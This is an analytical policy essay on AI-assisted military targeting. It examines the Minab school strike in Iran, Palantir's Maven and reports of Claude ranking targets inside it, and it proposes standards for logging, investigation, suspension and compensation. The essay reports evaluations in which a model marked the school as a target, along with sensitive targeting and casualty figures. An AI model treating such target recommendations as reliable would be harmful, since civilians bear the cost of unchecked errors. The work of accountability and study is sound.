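American officials have confirmed that they used AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said it could reduce work that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. He promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported, but he did not name the systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials did name the Maven Smart System and said the Pentagon relied on it to pick out priority targets and weapons.

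Palantir's Maven combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number at 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite or drone video, and people can then validate the labels. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. That is plausible when the software takes over searching and formatting, but less so when staff also stop checking.

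Defense One (2026) describes the planning process that Maven shortens. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Specialists then match targets with munitions, lawyers advise on the consequences, and planners turn the result into a war plan and orders for aircrews. Department policy requires that people select every target, but it does not specify how much they must know about a target before selecting it.

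There is less evidence about Claude. The Decoder cites reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian that Claude runs inside Maven, and that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* gives a similar account, citing Bloomberg's sources, and adds that the US kept using Claude despite the government's ban on Anthropic during their contract dispute. These reports do not separate what Claude did from what Maven's other software did.

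Steven Feldstein said at the Council on Foreign Relations that there had been over 13,000 strikes "with AI assistance". This could mean that software proposed a target, or only that it sorted some of the images in the file. The figure therefore indicates the scale of the campaign, but not how many targets AI chose.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had new entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

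The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. In July he said he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened.

People familiar with the Pentagon's own inquiry have been much clearer. By 11 March, the New York Times had learned of a preliminary finding that US forces carried out the strike by mistake. Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the Times report carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The Washington Post's sources, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also thought an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause.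 When CNN asked about the findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency referred it to the Pentagon and Centcom declined to comment, KEYT reported.

In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, which the Los Angeles Times carried. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the site kept its military label. It went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

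The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. On this account, each side could assume that the other was checking the data.

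No specialist in reducing civilian harm reviewed the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the department's teams for this work, by roughly 90% across several of them. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and planners had decided not to involve the team.

CNN's sources gave a different account of the warnings. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three of them said the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly showed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. They said senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike. It is unclear whether this platform was Maven or a separate program. Which account is correct matters for a standard, because an army that lacked warnings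 needs better software, but one that ignored them needs a rule that nobody can skip.

The age of the satellite imagery is also uncertain. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the New York Times found that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it was not clear enough to show them, or someone looked at the school without recognising it.

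### What the UN mission found

On 17 September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the Minab strike and that it was a war crime. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. According to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said US forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the Pentagon leaks. The mission found no evidence that the school had any military use, and concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

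The experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In their published replies, they attacked the Human Rights Council and did not address the evidence about the school.

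The mission reached a similar conclusion about an attack on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day. Gulf News reports that the attack killed 22 civilians, while Reuters reports that it killed or injured 22. Centcom has denied launching any strike into Lamerd that day. Neither article links AI to the attack.

The Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for months when Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying Iran's Press TV, reported in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab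 School Strike* (2026) that Tehran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

### Whether AI caused the strike

Nothing published so far shows that it did. The reported error was an old label in a database, and officers created the coordinates from it. Staff could have made the same mistake on paper. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show where the embassy had moved.

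Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry list overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, alongside outdated data, haste and staff cuts. Their claim is serious because they have seen the evidence, but they have not explained who relied on which output. A slower process would have given staff more chances to notice the playground, but nobody had corrected the wrong label during years of slower work before it was loaded into Maven.

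There is even less reason to blame Claude in particular. It was reportedly used in the campaign, but public reports do not describe anything it did with the Minab file.

Investigators may find it hard to go further without better records, and a military that does not know whether a strike relied on machine learning cannot show that its software was harmless. After a US strike in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

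### The two cases side by side

In this table, "documented" means officials have publicly confirmed the claim or anyone can check the evidence for it. "Alleged" means the claim comes from unnamed sources, leaks from the Pentagon's inquiry or outside researchers. "Denied" means the army or company concerned rejects the claim.

| | Gaza | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Documented: Gospel proposes targets. Alleged: Lavender marked suspected fighters for attack. Denied: that any AI system identifies terrorists. | Documented: AI sifted data to speed up targeting. Alleged: Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested and ranked targets. |
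| Data | Alleged: all four tools used faulty data and inexact approximations. Unknown: how current the data on each person was. | Documented: satellite images showed a separate school years earlier. Alleged: the targeting database still listed a military site. Denied: that Palantir was responsible for the data. |
| Human review | Alleged: about 20 seconds per person, mainly to check sex. Denied: the military says analysts examine each target independently. | Documented: policy requires people to select all targets. Alleged: some staff relied too much on Maven. Unknown: how long anyone spent on the school. |
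| Testing | Alleged: a hand check found errors in about 10% of cases. Unknown: whether anyone tested how well reviewers caught them. | Unknown: whether anyone tested Maven and its users together on out-of-date files. |
| Operating limits | Alleged: 15 or 20 civilian deaths accepted for a junior member, up to 100 for a commander. Denied: the military says it weighs harm for each target. | Alleged: senior officials ignored warnings to verify old intelligence. Unknown: whether any limit tied the number of targets to the number of reviewers. |
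| Records | Alleged: no assessments after strikes to improve the tools. Unknown: whether logs show what analysts read. | Documented: in a 2024 case, the military could not tell which strikes used machine learning. Unknown: whether it can for Minab. |

The testing row contains the least information, although testing is the area in which an army could most easily answer its critics without exposing a source or a target. It could publish how many deliberately planted errors its reviewers caught and how long they spent reviewing them.

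### What a standard might have prevented

Minab is the clearest case. Commercial images showed the school, so requiring planners to look at a recent image before approving a building would probably have prevented the mistake. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is stronger than usual here because the target was a fixed building that could be checked in advance. The missiles had to arrive together because the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but that does not explain why nobody checked the building beforehand.

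The checks would also have been feasible. Reviewing 1,000 targets at 45 minutes each would take 750 hours, which 30 people working twelve-hour shifts could finish in just over two days.

The example specification requires the software to show the strongest evidence against a nomination, but a search of the main database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, which was in a different system. A standard should therefore require the search to cover every place where analysts record doubts, and should block the target until someone has resolved them. A no-strike list has the same weakness, because it protects a school only if someone has recorded that the building is a school.

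Testing could have revealed what Centcom's staff wrongly expected of Maven. Testers could have seeded the target list with a few former barracks that had become clinics or schools, then checked whether anyone caught them. According to one person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and it has already found some anomalies. If that is right, the function could have been built before the war, and a buyer could have asked for it then.

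If CNN's sources are right, however, better warnings alone would not have saved the school, because senior officials could have ignored those too. Protecting it would also have required a lock on the strike that no one could lift without signing a reason. Even then, a commander under orders to hit everything on the first day might have signed.

In Gaza, a longer review with access to the raw intelligence would probably have removed some people from Lavender's list, but it would not have changed how many bystanders the army was reportedly willing to kill in each attack. Suppose an army attacks 100 listed people at home, accepts up to 15 bystander deaths each time, and has the wrong person in ten cases. It accepts up to 1,510 civilian deaths, including the ten people listed by mistake. With a perfect list, it would attack only the other 90 people but still accept up to 1,350 civilian deaths.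 These are upper limits, not predictions, but they show that accuracy helps little when an army accepts many bystander deaths per attack.

Waiting until people came home was also a choice, as was the reported use of unguided bombs against junior members to save more expensive bombs. A program that tracks a man to his house could also help an army strike him when he is away from his family. More accurate tracking would have made either kind of strike easier to carry out.

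The United States chose the pace of the first day and dismantled its civilian-harm teams. Hegseth also promised "no stupid rules of engagement". A full team might not have spotted the school, and the officials who described the inquiry do not claim that it would have. But the team's job included mapping the civilians around a target, and no software requirement would have restored its staff.

A standard can at least make such choices visible, for example by requiring a minister to sign any civilian-harm allowance before commanders apply it. Other armies, including the American one, have used similar figures, mainly to decide which strikes need a senior officer's approval. A number can be useful as a trigger for closer scrutiny, but standing permission to kill up to 15 civilians for any junior fighter is hard to reconcile with the case-by-case judgement that proportionality requires.

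## Records, investigation and redress

Suppose the invented brigade gets one strike wrong. At 06:40 a missile destroys a truck on the road out of town, and the damage assessment lists one launcher destroyed and two fighters killed. Nine days later a woman tells a hospital doctor that the truck was her husband's well-drilling rig, and that their 14-year-old daughter was riding with him. Unless somebody connects her account to the 06:40 strike, the army will keep counting it as a success.

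### The records an investigator needs

The investigator starts with the brigade's log, which should contain:

- the version of the model and its settings, including the threshold
- the data the software used, with the source and time of each item
- the nomination and the confidence the software stated
- what appeared on the reviewer's screen, which files she opened and for how long
- every later change to the target or its location
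- the reasons the reviewer and the commander gave at the time
- who approved the strike, and under what orders
- the crew's last video before firing, and the damage assessment

A record of what the crew's screen showed can change the lesson drawn from an incident. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the combat system on the Vincennes showed the Iranian airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew deferred to it, which would mean they trusted the system too much. Kahn and colleagues, as described earlier, say the system identified the airliner correctly and the crew overrode it, which would mean they trusted it too little.

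The army also has to keep its logs for many years. In 2015 Dutch air strikes on a car-bomb factory in Iraq ignited a munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians. Dutch responsibility became public only in 2019, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. If an army deletes its logs after two years, investigators in a case like that will have no logs to examine.

### Four explanations for one strike

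To find the cause, the investigator changes one thing at a time and asks whether the strike would still have happened.

| Explanation | What the records would show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | The software received a three-day-old picture of a real launcher, labelled as that morning's | Give the same model the correct picture. It makes no nomination. |
| Model error | The picture was current, but the software took drill pipes for launch tubes | Rerun the saved model on the saved picture. It makes the same mistake. |
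| Rushed review | The file included video of the rig drilling a well, but the reviewer spent 70 seconds on it and never played the video | Give the file to other reviewers for 45 minutes. Most reject the nomination. |
| Unlawful order | The reviewer wrote "drilling rig, man and child", and the commander attacked anyway | Read the orders and interview the staff. Better software or more time would have changed nothing. |

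More than one of these explanations can apply. If the log shows both a model error and a 70-second review, the finding should include both, because correcting either would probably have saved the driller and his daughter.

Calling a strike a "data error" can understate the planners' responsibility. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that these platforms can flag old data. It argues that if planners fed outdated data into the system, the failure was preventable. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI also left fewer chances to check such intelligence, but only the unpublished records could show which checks the software displaced.

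Language models complicate the reruns because they can answer differently each time. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) describes tests by the evaluation company Vals in which researchers gave AI models satellite pictures of the Minab school from 2024 and 2025, when a wall already separated it from the base. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials in which the researchers said the images were real. An investigator who reran such a model once would have almost a one-in-three chance of seeing no error. The tests were simplified and do not show that any of these models played a part in the strike, but they suggest that newer pictures alone would not make such a model safe.

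### Finding out who died

Analysts often have to assess damage from the air. After the 06:40 strike, they saw a burned truck and two bodies, and recorded the bodies as fighters because the target nomination listed the truck as a launcher. They repeated a mistake that the assessment should have exposed. A separate team should describe the footage before reading the nomination, and should be free to record a person's status as "unknown". Even careful analysts cannot use aerial footage to count people buried under a roof or those who die in hospital a week later.

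Relatives, doctors, reporters and casualty recorders can often find out about these deaths. US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to submit allegations. But when Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, it was told that the command had no infrastructure for such reports, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. In May 2026 the top US commander in the Iran war said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon had stopped funding a database that could have helped.

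Outside reports can also be wrong. An armed group may describe its dead fighters as civilians, and a frightened witness may misremember the hour. Staff should match each report to the strike log by time and place, then look for photographs, burial records and other witnesses. In the invented case, these checks would lead staff to replace "two fighters" with the names of a well-driller and his daughter.

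### How confirmed deaths can mislead

Suppose that before the brigade had the tool, it carried out 100 strikes. Outsiders reported 20 civilian deaths, and staff examined all 20 and confirmed 15. With the tool, the brigade carries out 400 strikes and outsiders report 80 deaths, but its overworked staff examine only eight and confirm six. Confirmed deaths fall from 15 to 1.5 per 100 strikes because staff examine only a tenth of the reported deaths. Outsiders reported 20 deaths per 100 strikes in both periods, and staff confirmed three quarters of those they examined, so the tenfold fall is not evidence that the tool made strikes safer.

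Real undercounts can be larger. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

An army should publish confirmed, unresolved and rejected reports separately, and should never count an unresolved report of a death as zero deaths. It should also publish the number of strikes and the share of reports its staff have examined.

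Even an accurate count of civilian deaths is weak evidence of how much the software contributed to them. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, quotes Airwars figures of 64 US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. But the US also loosened its targeting rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven to separate its effect from the effects of these changes.

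### When to suspend the system

The brigade's order already suspends the tool after a strike on the wrong object, but the brigade thought it had hit the right one. A report from outside the brigade must therefore also be able to trigger a suspension.

Waiting for statistical proof that a tool is worse than promised would take too long. Suppose the ministry accepts that one strike in 100 may hit the wrong object. Even a tool that meets this standard would hit three or more wrong objects in 100 strikes about 8% of the time, and four or more about 2% of the time, so a statistician might wait for the fourth before concluding that the tool fell short. The army can learn sooner from near misses, such as wrong targets that a crew catches just before firing, but only if crews can report them without getting colleagues into trouble.

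An example rule might read:

> The inspectorate shall suspend the tool for a type of target within 24 hours if there is a credible report that a strike the tool nominated hit the wrong object, or if crews stop strikes on three wrong targets in a week. It shall suspend the tool entirely if the log of any strike is missing or altered. The tool may return to use only after investigators find the cause and the head of testing approves the repair.

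The enemy could send false reports to get the tool switched off. A report should count as credible only if it matches the time and place of a logged strike and includes evidence, such as a photograph or a hospital record.

The findings then have to change how people build and use the tool. The supplier should add drilling rigs to the training data, while the testers keep some rig pictures back for the retest. Reviewers should study the case, and other brigades using the tool should hear about it the same week. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that CNN found in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review tied to the Minab strike. Any lessons from that review reached other targeting staff late, if at all.

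### Who is responsible

Existing law assigns responsibility at several levels. A state answers for what its armed forces do, and under Additional Protocol I it may owe compensation for violations. Commanders answer for unlawful orders, and for crimes by subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Reviewers and crews answer for knowingly taking part in an unlawful attack. Developers who knowingly help commit a crime may be complicit, but otherwise their duties come mostly from contracts. Crootof notes that US military contractors have indemnity from product liability, so others bear the losses caused by defects in their products.

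The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also says that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have been illegal, but an army using such a mechanism investigates its own conduct.

Critics say AI leaves an accountability gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did, since neither its programmers nor its commander would control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch argues that it would be hard to convict operators for the unpredictable actions of a machine they could not understand, and hard to hold its programmers liable under civil law.

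The usual reply is that the law has always addressed people. If a commander uses a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, that decision may itself violate the duty to take precautions. This reply works well for establishing state responsibility. In the driller's case, the state is responsible if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, without proof that an officer meant to kill a civilian.

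It works less well for individuals. The reviewer believed the truck was a launcher, the commander believed the reviewer, and the engineers had never seen a local drilling rig. A court would probably not convict any of them of a war crime. But Crootof describes the same problem in two American strikes in Afghanistan that nobody blamed on AI. A 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians. She agrees that criminal liability should require a wilful act, but thinks this creates a loophole for accidents.

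The gap therefore existed before AI, though AI can widen it by giving everyone involved a better reason for an honest mistake. Some cases may count as reckless, as the UN mission's finding on Minab suggests, but courts have disagreed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime.

An army can close part of the gap by disciplining its own officers. It can punish an officer for approving a strike without opening the evidence, exceeding the workload limit or disabling the log, regardless of what the strike hit. The officer who gave two reviewers 400 nominations should face more serious questions than the reviewer who had 70 seconds to check one. The army should not punish people who promptly report honest mistakes, or they will hide near misses.

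### What the family should receive

Human Rights Watch asks states to give people harmed by military AI an accessible way to obtain a remedy. For the driller's widow, this would begin with a corrected record that names her husband and daughter. Somebody should tell her, in her own language, what the army believed, what it got wrong and what it has changed. "The software made an error" would be a poor explanation, because people decided to rely on the software. An apology should come from an officer senior enough to speak for the army. Governments that worry an apology will count as an admission of guilt can pass a law to prevent this.

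The US Army gave explanations of this kind to some of its own soldiers' families. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. In November a brigadier general briefed at least three of the families separately, near their homes, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. One briefing lasted about three hours, although the report of nearly 400 pages was unpublished and heavily redacted. The families still complained about a lack of accountability. The United States had announced no compensation for the families in Minab by October, the journalist Jeremy Scahill said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Kuwait briefings show that an army can tell relatives a good deal about an attack without publishing its secrets, although it has special duties to its own soldiers' families and can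 reach them far more easily than families in Minab.

Payments have often been small. After the 2015 strike in Afghanistan, the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed. A flat rate is quick and treats every life alike, but it gives a family with five children no more than a family with none. The ministry could pay the same sum for each death and add support for dependants, medical care and the lost rig. Accepting the money should not require the widow to give up a legal claim or agree that the strike was lawful. She may need to receive it discreetly, because the armed group might steal it or accuse her of helping the enemy.

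A person seeking redress for a death should be able to make a claim by telephone or through a doctor, without a lawyer. They should only have to show who died, where and roughly when, because the army holds the other evidence. If the army rejects the claim, an independent panel should hear an appeal.

Crootof argues for compensating harmed civilians even when nobody has committed a crime, partly because the cost would give governments another reason to prevent accidents. A rich army might make small payments without changing its conduct, so compensation should not replace discipline or prosecution.

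### The US civilian-harm programme

The United States had been putting much of this in place. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, and by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). A database for civilian-harm records was due to open in October 2025.

Hegseth then cut the programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. Central Command had warned him that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Pentagon's central office for this work shrank from 40 people to nine, and it may not investigate major incidents such as Minab, according to officials quoted in Turse's (2026) *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff,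 Brought in AI Assessments*. After the cuts, Southern Command could not establish the full extent of civilian harm from its January 2026 operation in Venezuela, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

The office is also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. This could help nine people sort thousands of reports, but if the assistant uses the targeting system's data, it may repeat the error that led to the strike.

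In May 2026 the Inspector General found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's objectives and might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. Just Security concludes that the Pentagon is breaking the law.

In April the same under secretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to those harmed. In August ProPublica reported only that a partial revival might come soon. The Pentagon says it remains committed to reducing civilian harm.

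The nearest international counterpart is a contact group that the United States and the Netherlands founded in 2023 to share good practice. It met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without the United States. The group is small and informal, and governments would still have to investigate harm and pay families themselves.

### Secrecy and independent access

Armies have good reasons to keep parts of an investigation secret, since a full log might reveal an informant or teach an armed group how to disguise its launchers. But when an army publishes nothing, people have to judge competing leaks. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed humans for the Minab strike, while officials later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. Both accounts could be true, but outsiders cannot check either while the Pentagon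 withholds its report.

An investigation's purpose and independence also matter. The Army's inquiry into the Kuwait attack sought to establish facts, not wrongdoing, and it recommended no discipline, according to Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded there, wants an outside investigation because the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

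For the invented ministry, an inspectorate outside the army's chain of command should have security clearance, access to every log and the power to question staff. It should be able to bring in its own technical experts, because the supplier and the brigade both have a stake in the result. The law could require it to give the family an explanation within 60 days, publish a summary within six months and send the full report to a parliamentary committee. The army could ask it to remove a source's name or a sensor's range, but not the cause of the strike or the number of dead. The inspectorate should control the publication date, because a minister facing an election has a reason to delay.
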